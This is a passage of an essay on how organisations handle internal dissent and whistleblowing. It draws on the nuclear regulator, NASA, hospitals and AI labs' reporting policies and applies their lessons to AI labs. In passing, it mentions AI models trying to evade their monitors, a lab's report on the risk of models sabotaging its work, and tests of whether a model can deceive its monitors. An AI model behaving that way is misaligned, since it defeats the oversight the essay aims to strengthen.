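The old goal of 135 business days allowed 10 for screening the opinion, 10 for trying to settle it informally, 10 for appointing the panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. The report doesn't bind the decision-maker, who normally heads the office whose position is in dispute but must give reasons that an independent reader could follow. If the critic appeals, the case goes to the agency's top official or to the commissioners, who don't have to appoint a new panel.

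Critics must carry out a decision even while they dispute it. They can ask a manager to file on their behalf and keep their name confidential, but the NRC directive does not guarantee confidentiality, and it excludes anonymous opinions.

Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that the plant hadn't shown it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults, as its licence required. He non-concurred on an inspection report in 2012 and filed a DPO in 2013. The agency rejected the DPO and then his appeal in 2014, with written reasons, while the plant kept running. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, first raised doubts about cracked steam-generator tubes in 1991 and waited ten years for an answer, a delay that made it of little use to anyone deciding whether to run a reactor. In 2001 the agency's Advisory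 Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, found that several of his points had merit.

### Few cases, and little data on fairness

Staff seldom use either procedure. Charts in the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* show no more than 25 non-concurrences and 10 DPOs a year through 2019. By 2026, the combined total was about ten or fewer a year, out of thousands of decisions.

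Low numbers could mean that informal discussion works or that people are afraid. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), by a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, discusses a survey of how free staff felt to use the procedures. The same campaign group accused the agency of punishing whistleblowers in *U.S. Nuclear Safety Improving, but NRC Withholding Safety Data and Punishing Whistleblowers* (2015). The agency studied reprisals in 2018 and revised both directives partly in response. None of this establishes how many critics' careers suffered. In 2016, seven of the agency's own engineers raised a flaw in reactors' electrical systems through a petition process meant for the public, which suggests they had limited confidence in the internal routes.

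*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures, including trust, independence, the quality of reviews and the time they took. The agency's tracking data could confirm only the complaints about time, because it contained nothing specific to the other concerns.

Managers and staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. They also rejected the number of filings as a measure of success, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. They preferred to ask whether everyone had followed the agency's values. That would measure the treatment of critics better than the quality of decisions, since a regulator could treat every critic kindly and still decide wrongly.

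The share of objections that lead to a change would be more informative, because a long run of rejections is suspicious. At ten cases a year, an outsider who knew the outcomes could see a run of twenty within two years. Harrison found that the US Food and Drug Administration had improved its staff survey results by making differing opinions more visible, and recommended that the NRC also be more open about outcomes.

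### Faster answers in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter targets, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The goal for a DPO fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days. The agency saves time partly by freeing reviewers from their other work, which they previously did alongside the review.

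The shorter deadline should help critics as well as managers, because the disputed position stands while a differing professional opinion (DPO) is pending, so a slow review favours the agency. But a complicated case may need more than four weeks, and the panel alone used to have fifteen.

The new screening tool is more worrying. It ranks objections by their importance for safety, and the agency gives more resources to those ranked higher. Congress had asked for this in the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, and Mike King, the agency's top staff official, told Nuclear News that many past cases weren't very significant. He may be right, but people who raise safety objections often disagree with managers about how significant a problem is. NASA's managers had treated foam strikes as a maintenance issue, and a screen that relied on their view would have given the concerns of Columbia's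 engineers a quick and shallow review. Someone who had no part in the disputed decision should do the ranking, and the critic should be able to challenge it.

The agency is also changing many of its rules at once under a May 2025 executive order. Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* explains that the order also shrinks the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. That committee found merit in Hopenfeld's case, and the directives allow staff to discuss open dissents at its public meetings.

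Written dissents also create records that legislators can request. On 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur wrote to the agency asking for every non-concurrence and DPO about the new rules, and management's response to each, within 15 days (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could ask because the agency has to keep such records, which would not exist if the objections had been made only in meetings.

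### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's rules give someone who disagrees with a decision three options: accept it, disagree but support it, or file a *formal dissent*, which NASA used to call a dissenting opinion. For a formal dissent, the dissenter and the decision-maker write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their two positions and the reasons for each. They take this to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The dissenter receives the decision in writing, and it goes into the project's records. In an urgent case, they can argue in person and write it up afterwards. While the dissent is pending, a project manager can go ahead at their own risk after telling the level above.

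The joint account is a good idea, but the nuclear procedures include only part of it, an agreed summary of the issues. If Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers had needed to list the facts they agreed on, somebody might have noticed that they were leaving out the flights with undamaged O-rings.

In June 2006, NASA gave two senior officials a good hearing when they opposed launching the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against flying because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained why. He thought the danger was more to the shuttle than to the crew, who could shelter on the space station, and that waiting would leave less time for later flights. Scolese and O'Connor wrote their objections on the launch certificate and chose not to appeal. Discovery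 returned safely, and both kept senior posts. Their criticism passed all four tests for effectiveness, although it did not stop the launch. But they were among the most senior people at the agency, and a junior engineer would have had more to fear.

NASA faced a harder test with Boeing's Starliner capsule, which took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed on the way. For weeks, Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the astronauts home, while some NASA engineers doubted it. On 24 August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. NASA's head, Bill Nelson, recalled that the shuttles Challenger and Columbia had been lost in a culture where people couldn't bring information forward. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

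NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, cast doubt on what had looked like a success for dissent. The agency now classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware, and found that engineers had often stopped short of identifying the causes of thruster failures on earlier test flights. People told the investigators that leaders had dismissed input that didn't fit the outcome they wanted, and that meetings about the crew's return had descended into shouting. Jared Isaacman, by then the head of NASA, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership.

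The sceptics got their way on the return flight, so the organisation would have looked healthy from the result alone. Most technical disagreements are settled in ordinary meetings before any formal dissent, so the right to file one does little for someone whose colleagues shout them down in those meetings.

Charles Camarda, the best-known critic of NASA's Artemis Moon programme, had no right to use the procedure because he had retired. The Orion capsule's heat shield lost chunks on an uncrewed flight in 2022, and NASA decided to fly a crew behind the same kind of shield on a gentler return path. Camarda, a former astronaut and an expert on heat shields, thought NASA didn't understand the problem well enough. In January 2026 Isaacman invited him to go through the data with the engineers, but he left unconvinced. The crew returned safely in April, but that is weak evidence about who was right,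 since a safe return would be likely even if the risk of disaster were one in ten.

### When an answer changes nothing

The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, guarantees an answer but seldom changes policy. Diplomats send a message to the policy planning staff, who must normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. In 2017 about a thousand people signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, and his spokesman said they should "get with the program" or go.

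Diplomats often object to a policy that the president has chosen openly, and the officials who write the reply can't reverse it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a proposal for a government programme to build highly capable AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) distinguishes channels that only report dissent to leaders from those that try to resolve it. She notes that agencies tend to use resolution procedures for technical dissents. A panel can investigate whether a cracked tube will hold, but not whether a travel ban is just. An AI lab will get both kinds of objection, and should tell critics which kind it thinks it has received. It should test a claim that a monitor misses one attack in five, but whoever sets the strategy should answer an objection that the lab shouldn't be racing.

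### Critics who argue because they were told to

A company could appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against each release rather than wait for dissent. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, groups that heard a devil's advocate attack a plan made better decisions than groups that received only an expert's recommendation.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared appointed critics with sincere ones. Some groups included a person who really held a minority view, and others had someone playing devil's advocate. The group either didn't know what the advocate believed, knew that the advocate agreed with the case they were making, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues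 found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

The findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. Both rely mainly on short exercises, often with students, and a group that produces more ideas doesn't necessarily make a safer decision. Still, the 2001 results suggest that assigned dissent poses a danger in a lab, because executives who hear a team argue against release as part of its job may come away more confident than before, and may also believe that they have heard the opposition.

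Many labs have *red teams*, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. This work doesn't depend on sincerity, because a successful attack is evidence whatever the attacker believes. A team told to argue against releasing the model is different, because its case rests partly on judgement. The lab should first ask who has doubts and let those people speak in their own names. If nobody has any, an appointed critic is better than none, but the record should show that the role was assigned. The team should also be free to report that it found no good case against release, because otherwise executives will learn to discount whatever it writes.

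A junior researcher who fears being labeled a troublemaker may find it easier to object when a manager has assigned them that role. Nemeth's results suggest that assigning the role also makes the objection less persuasive, even when the person believes it. Collecting written doubts from every reviewer, as suggested earlier for launch reviews, would protect people without asking them to act as critics.

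### What the labs promise their critics

None of the three best-known labs appears to guarantee in its published policies that an employee who files a technical objection will get a written answer. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* doesn't commit the company to giving employees reasons. Its April 2025 safety framework allows employees to ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendation by its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. This helps a critic prepare an objection, but the framework doesn't require anyone to answer it.

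Anthropic has a more detailed anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The company committed to protecting staff from retaliation, tracking and investigating reports, and documenting its response to those it confirmed. Reports about the officer's conduct could go to members of the board, which also received regular updates on serious cases and overall trends.

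This process records complaints and gets some of them to the board, but it is meant for reports of broken rules. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of model tests three days late. An employee could more easily use the process to report a delay like that than to argue that tests completed on time weren't hard enough.

The critical reviews that Anthropic attaches to its risk reports are a better place for such opinions. In 2025 the company published a trial report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also published reviews of the report by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal group that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, and by METR, an outside evaluator. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning.

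Attaching the review works much like a non-concurrence form, because anyone who reads the company's argument can read the objections too. The May 2025 policy also required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, before proceeding with a model based on a capability report. The reviewers are appointed critics, but they specialise in finding such flaws and can reach their own conclusions, so they are much closer to sincere dissenters than someone briefly assigned to play devil's advocate. The main gap is that an evaluator on another team, who may know about the worst problem, has no comparable right to have an objection attached.

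OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Stelling and colleagues explain that for an AI model, the argument is usually that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

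Such a document gives a critic a specific claim to dispute. Suppose a safety case relies on monitors catching 99% of a model's attempts to evade its restrictions. An engineer who has seen them miss 3 of 20 attempts could challenge that claim, and the reviewers would have to explain the difference or change the number. (If the monitors caught 99%, they would miss three or more of 20 independent attempts only about 0.1% of the time.) Besides a compulsory review, this requires that the engineer be allowed to read the safety case, that the objection stay attached to it, and that the board see both. OpenAI could add these rights in a page of rules.

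### Copying the nuclear procedure

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting the DPO for a government AI project. Three technical experts from outside the critic's chain of command, perhaps drawn from the project's internal auditors, would review each dissent as a panel. The critic could act through a surrogate and could appeal. Contractors would have the same access as employees, which they don't have at the nuclear regulator. She warns that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using government dissent channels, even where agencies forbid retaliation.

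Her proposal describes the nuclear process as a way to reach consensus, which is too generous because the office head can reject the panel's advice. The surrogate also protects the critic less than she suggests, because at least one manager knows the critic's identity. A private lab that copied the procedure should give the final decision to somebody who isn't responsible for the launch, and let the critic choose a surrogate from outside management.

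The lab would also have to choose between the two nuclear procedures for decisions that can't wait. A release resembles a draft document, so the lab could hold the model back until it has answered the objection, as the NRC normally does with a non-concurrence. With an 11-to-15-day target, any employee could then delay a launch by two or three weeks, and competitors would notice. The lab could limit the hold to objections that an independent screener considers serious, and answer the rest while the launch goes ahead. Even a brief hold could matter more for staff use of a new model, which can begin long before release.

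The reviews themselves would take little staff time. The NRC has had roughly 2,800 employees and about ten cases a year. At the same rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would have about 18 cases a year. If each took three reviewers 15 working days, the total would be 18 × 3 × 15 = 810 working days, or about four full-time employees. AI staff may disagree more often than nuclear regulators do, but even five times as many cases would need only about 18 full-time employees.

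Stelling and colleagues offer another reason to think labs could do this soon. A company that matched the highest score any company earned on each governance criterion would score 75%, while the typical company scored 20%. They suggest that labs can borrow governance practices from established industries, whereas the science of measuring AI risk is still developing. They also found that most companies make almost no commitments to identify previously unknown dangers. A dissent procedure is one of the few ways to bring a danger missing from the framework to the people who approve a release.

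## Hotlines, speak-up guardians and internal investigations

A dissent procedure suits people who are willing to sign their names and whose managers aren't part of the problem. Somebody who thinks their manager is hiding test results needs a way to report it without going through that manager. Most large companies offer a hotline, usually a website and phone number run by an outside firm that sends reports to the company's compliance or legal department. English hospitals also have speak-up guardians whom staff can go to with concerns.

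### The route of a report

Suppose an evaluator on a team of six at an AI lab believes that her team leader left failed runs out of the results he sent to a launch review. She reports this through the hotline without giving her name.

At intake, the company most needs a way to reply to the person reporting. A good system gives her a case number and a password, so that an investigator can ask, for example, which runs are missing. Without that exchange, a vague report stalls, and OpenAI warns staff that it may not be able to investigate vague reports. Its anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, allows messages in both directions.

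OpenAI then has to classify the report as misconduct, which it investigates, or as a safety concern, which it only reviews. The two categories overlap. Its policy puts intentional breaches of safety policies under misconduct, and non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, under safety concerns. The evaluator knows that runs are missing but not whether her leader left them out on purpose, so OpenAI would have to guess his intentions before deciding whether to investigate them. It could avoid this by treating doubtful reports as possible misconduct until someone has checked.

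The company also has to make sure that the investigator doesn't depend on the person under investigation. OpenAI commits to checking for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report. Avoiding a conflict is easy when the report is about a team leader but hard when it is about the chief executive, because everyone in the compliance department ultimately works for the chief executive.

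The investigator collects documents and interviews people. A compliance officer can establish that the runs are missing, but may not be able to tell whether the team leader hid failures or legitimately removed corrupted data. The people who could tell are probably his colleagues. At OpenAI, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources and then takes them to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". If that manager needs the team leader for a launch in two weeks, the manager will have a reason to prefer a mild outcome.

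The company then needs to tell the evaluator what happened. Privacy may prevent it from saying whether it disciplined her leader, but it can tell her whether the launch reviewers have now seen the missing runs. If employees don't learn what came of their reports, they may go to the press. A journalist writing in Transformer recalls that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with had first tried an official channel, without success.

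The board should learn about serious cases individually and about the rest in summary. The summary needs to cover how senior the accused were, how long the cases took and how many of the people who made reports have since left the company, because directors would learn very little from "12 reports received, 12 closed".

### Why a small team makes anonymity hard

Five people besides the leader could have noticed the missing runs. If the evaluator asked about the runs at last week's meeting, the leader will suspect her first. If he thinks she is ten times as likely to have written the report as each of her four colleagues, he will put the chance that she wrote it at 10/14, or about 71%, even though he has learned nothing from the hotline's software about who did.

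The investigation can make the critic even easier to identify, because a request for the logs of three particular runs reveals what she knew. Investigators can hide their interest by asking several teams for a whole quarter's records, or by waiting a few weeks. They can also ask the critic which details would give her away. These precautions all take time, so they help little if the launch is only days away.

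Software can't protect people who report anonymously from an executive determined to identify them. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior recruit, but they failed. British regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018, but he kept his job.

If a leader can guess who wrote an anonymous report, the evaluator who wrote it may do better to give her name in confidence to an investigator she trusts, because a company can hardly watch for retaliation against someone it can't identify.

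### What hotline records show

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the largest study of hotlines, uses records of nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, all customers of the hotline provider NAVEX. Companies whose staff reported more later faced fewer and smaller material lawsuits and government fines. In an earlier version with about 1.2 million reports, a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

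For a company that would otherwise face 100 lawsuits, that means about 93. The difference is modest, and heavier hotline use may not have caused it. Every company in the data had a hotline, so the study compares heavy use with light use, and neither was randomly assigned. Good management could lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits, and statistical controls for size and industry can't fully rule that out. Some of the benefit may also come from keeping disputes inside the company, which is good for the company but not always for the public. Still, the study undermines the belief that a busy hotline is a sign of a bad company.

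AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a firm that sells whistleblowing systems. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their channels had uncovered over 80% of the damage. They could count only damage that somebody had uncovered, so the true share must be lower.

According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. This suggests that internal reporting can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely a hotline report is to lead to retaliation. Most people report internally first, including three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021, and an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential external tip it never hears about. The figure is still a good reason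 to take legal advice before making a serious internal report.

### Why counts mislead

A company with 200 problems will receive 20 reports if its staff report 10% of them, while a company with 100 problems will receive 30 if its staff report 30%. A director who compared only the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the second company had more problems.

To interpret the number of reports it receives, a company needs to estimate what share of problems people report. It can ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they saw a serious problem in the past year and whether they reported it. If a tenth of those who saw one reported it, 20 reports suggest about 200 problems, or fewer if several people saw the same one. The survey will have errors, because people forget and some won't trust it, but it would at least help distinguish a company with few problems from one where people rarely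 report them.

The subject of the reports matters too. NAVEX's customers received a median of roughly 1.6 reports per 100 employees in 2023, more than half of them about how people treat one another at work. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get about 80 reports a year, and perhaps only a handful would concern the safety of a model. If the lab published only a total, a rise in complaints about rude managers could hide that safety reports had stopped.

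### Guardians in English hospitals

Robert Francis, who had led the inquiry into Stafford Hospital, published a second review, *Freedom to Speak Up*, in February 2015. He recommended that every trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or clinics, appoint someone who would hear staff concerns and have direct access to the chief executive and the board. A National Guardian's Office opened in 2016 to train and support these appointees, who are called Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. A guardian listens, takes the concern to someone who can deal with it, and checks what was done about it, but normally doesn't investigate.

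Staff have used speak-up guardians heavily. Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18, 20,000 in 2021–22 and 32,000 in 2023–24. In 2023–24, about one case in ten was anonymous and just under one in five involved patient safety. In about 4% of cases, people said they had suffered for speaking up.

The guardians' caseload grew by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but the health service's annual staff survey shows no matching rise in confidence. In 2021 about 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and about half were confident that their organisation would address it. Both figures were almost the same in 2024. Confidence might have fallen without the guardians in those difficult years, and a service with about two cases for every 100 staff may help many people without changing a national average. The caseload shows that people will talk to a guardian,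 but not that they trust the managers who receive the concern next.

In 2022, Aled Jones, Jill Maben and colleagues published an evaluation of the scheme, funded by the British government's National Institute for Health and Care Research. They interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts in depth. Trusts had set up the role in very different ways. Some guardians had protected time and a board that listened to them, while others fitted the work around another job. Guardians spent much of their time on cases of bullying and poor behaviour, which left little for finding patterns across cases. That is a serious loss, because a guardian who hears from many departments may be the only person able to see that several small complaints have the same cause.

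In July 2025 Penny Dash's review of patient-safety bodies recommended ending the national office as a separate organisation and moving its functions elsewhere, and the government agreed. Local guardians were to stay, but they may find it harder to challenge a chief executive without an outside body to turn to, since the trust they may have to criticise also employs them.

A lab could copy the useful part of this cheaply. One respected researcher, with two protected days a week and a regular meeting with the board, could help colleagues work out whether a worry is worth pursuing and who should hear it, which a hotline can't do. The lab would need to guarantee the researcher's next job, so that their promotion didn't depend on people they had annoyed.

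### Asking first at Johns Hopkins

When Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large hospital and university group in Baltimore, it already had policies that encouraged staff to speak up. *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* (2019) describes confidential interviews in 2014 with 20 senior leaders and 47 frontline staff. The researchers found a culture of fear and a widespread belief that speaking up was futile.

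Between 2014 and 2016 the hospital shared the findings with staff, combined its scattered procedures for handling disruptive behaviour into one formal system, trained leaders to encourage people to speak up, and taught staff to handle difficult conversations. Sharing the findings first was sensible because telling staff what they had said in confidence showed that somebody had listened before anyone asked them to take further risks.

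The study is more useful for finding out what is wrong than for fixing it, because it covers one organisation with no comparison group and so can't show how much any of the four measures helped. It also dealt with bad behaviour by colleagues, which most people can recognise, whereas a lab would have to add technical review for concerns about a model.

### What the labs promise

In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories began Publish Your Policies, a campaign asking AI companies first to publish their whistleblowing policies and then to report how their whistleblowing systems perform. OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. By then, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only fragments of theirs, and no company had reported how its system performs.

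The table lists what the five largest Western labs have published or disclosed to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Full policy, revised 12 January 2026 | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy only | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct; the whistleblower policy is internal | None |
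| Contractors | Covered | Covered, according to Anthropic; details unclear | Covered | Covered, according to Meta | Unclear |
| Safety concerns that break no rule | Covered, but with a review instead of an investigation | Outside the public policy; covered internally, according to Anthropic | Covered, according to Google | Covered, according to Meta | Not covered in 2025; breaches of law only |
| Who handles reports | Compliance, with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns the officer | Board or audit committee, compliance and legal, and human resources, according to Google | Compliance and legal; new AI protocol in development | Compliance and legal |
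| Deadlines | For misconduct: reply in 2 business days, update in 30 days | None found | Reply in 7 days, updates in 30 and outcome in 90, according to Google | Not public | None in 2025 |
| Outcome statistics | None | None published | None | None | None |

OpenAI's policy is the most complete. It grew from three pages to thirteen in the January revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges that the company wholly or partly addressed 8 of the campaign group's 13 recommendations on the earlier version, though OpenAI told the group it was already rewriting the policy. AIWI's reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who wrote about the steel company's rule-free space and helped lead work on ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems.

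The revision moved the central role from OpenAI's lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company, to its compliance team. AIWI still couldn't tell how independent that team is from executives. It also found no right of appeal and no commitment to report on how well the system works. Outside the European Union, OpenAI doesn't promise to ask for people's consent before sharing their identity with those who need to know.

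OpenAI sets out the deadlines in its steps for handling misconduct and gives none for safety concerns. The company may apply the same deadlines to both, but an engineer who reports a weak monitor shortly before a launch can't count on a reply within two days.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is narrower, covering only reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can make these reports either openly or anonymously through NAVEX. Anthropic hasn't published its policies on other misconduct. AIWI published its first analysis of the public policy on 18 December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute later scored version 3.3, dated 24 March 2026.

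The weak point is that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy that the critic says the company has broken. Jared Kaplan held the role when AIWI wrote. Reports about the officer's own conduct now go to Anthropic's president, another senior executive. The old rule, which allowed them to go to members of the board, was better. Many reports will involve both the policy and the officer's conduct, since an evaluator who thinks a test was inadequate may also be questioning the officer who accepted it.

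Anthropic commits to monitoring how well staff and managers follow the policy, through internal and external reviews. AIWI found no other leading AI company that had made the same commitment publicly. Anthropic has also informally shared figures on the channel's use in a review with METR, the outside evaluator. Publishing a few of those figures every year would take little work.

The other three labs ask outsiders to trust policies they can't read. Meta says that under its new protocol staff will be able to report a breach of its safety framework or a catastrophic danger anonymously, and that every report will reach its chief AI officer. That officer has the power to act but also the most to lose from a delay. Google covers its extended workforce and promises not to retaliate, but a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies, which AIWI cites, placed its whistleblowing system among the bottom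 three.

### Scores out of ten

The Future of Life Institute has scored these policies three times, on 29 criteria in five categories.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the jump in scores between July and December 2025 probably came from better information rather than rapid reform. In July, the Future of Life Institute gave a company no points wherever it could find no evidence. The criteria hardly changed after that, but the winter edition was the first in which five companies answered the institute's survey, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Google DeepMind's score for AI-specific protections rose from 0.5 to 9 without any new public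 policy.

OpenAI provides the clearest test, because its public policy was the same document in both editions. Its score for protecting staff who go to the press as a last resort rose from 0 in July to 10 in December, when the Future of Life Institute had the company's own answers. The score fell to 5 in 2026, even though OpenAI's new policy described this protection for the first time, in its European appendix.

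Some of the later rise is real. OpenAI went from 0 to 10 on prompt acknowledgement and on timely feedback after adding deadlines, and Anthropic went from 0 to 10 on access to its policy after publishing it. But the July 2026 scores are too close for the ranking to mean much. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy plainly provides for it and the company scored 10 in both earlier editions. This criterion is one of eight in its category, and each category counts for a fifth of the total, so correcting the mark to 10 would add 0.25 (10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5) and bring OpenAI to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind.

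The criteria on which every lab scored zero are more informative than the ranking. In July 2026 no company earned a point for measuring whether its system works, having outsiders certify it, or monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes. OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after some investigations end, which is too early to catch a poor annual review or a missed promotion.

A high score wouldn't prove that a channel is safe to use, because the institute bases it on what companies write and say about their policies. The institute grades their record separately, and there it looks for an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The English health service, which has guardians and has published figures for years, would fall about eight points short on a similar question in its own survey.

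### Should internal audit receive the reports?

Most large companies have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to a committee of the board instead of management. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that AI labs should have one too. He suggests that it could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

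The case for this is strongest when a report concerns an executive. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of costs as investments. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee, and the company dismissed Sullivan within weeks. A compliance officer who reported only to Sullivan would have had no one else to take it to.

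Auditors could also make it easier to protect anonymity. They examine teams on a regular schedule and ask for large amounts of material, so a visit to the evaluator's team needn't reveal that anyone complained. They would find the missing runs in the same kinds of records they request from every team.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability. At Wells Fargo, for example, staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and a 2017 investigation for the bank's independent directors found that internal audit had generally judged the controls on sales practices to be effective. If auditors trained in finance missed fake bank accounts, they could easily miss a flawed test of whether a model can deceive its monitors.

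Running a hotline would also compromise the auditors' work, because they would be responsible for a system they ought to be checking. A lab could limit this problem by leaving routine complaints with compliance and sending auditors only reports about executives or compliance itself. An outside firm could then audit the whole channel. The lab's auditors would still need researchers who can read an evaluation, and a budget that the executives they investigate can't cut.

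## Contracts, dismissal and legal protection

Even an auditor who reports to the board can do little for critics whose managers control their work, pay and access. Without dismissing a critic, a manager can leave them out of meetings, move them to another project, block their access to the test results that worried them or write them a poor review. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an employer can normally dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. A dismissed critic may still face a lawsuit over an agreement they signed on their first day.

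### What lab staff sign

Lab staff usually sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal what the company hasn't published. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and uses only published facts. A former evaluator who writes that a lab's published safety tests are too easy would breach a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement. If she adds an unpublished test score, she may breach both.

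Labs have good reasons to keep some things confidential, since a leaked model design could help a competitor or a hostile government. But almost any specific safety warning contains something the company hasn't published, so under a broad confidentiality agreement the company can treat most serious criticism that reaches outsiders as a breach. A clause that bans all criticism of a lab's safety is much harder to justify.

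In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (in a passage Willison quotes on his blog) that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

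Because the agreement was secret, outsiders who heard no complaints from former employees couldn't tell whether those people had none or were bound by contract not to voice them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Executives don't always read every line of the long legal documents they sign, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew. Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms unless the company had made the same promise in return.

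OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees by leaving them out of share sales. Its shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, so people could sell them only when the company organised a sale. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had decided to let current and former staff sell on the same terms.

OpenAI has since dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising such concerns publicly. Both companies still appear to hold these positions, though a company can revise a policy more easily than a signed contract.

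In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, based on a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had contracts that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving. They stay on full pay, but a researcher who quits in protest may be unable to do the work they are best at during that time.

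### How often critics suffer

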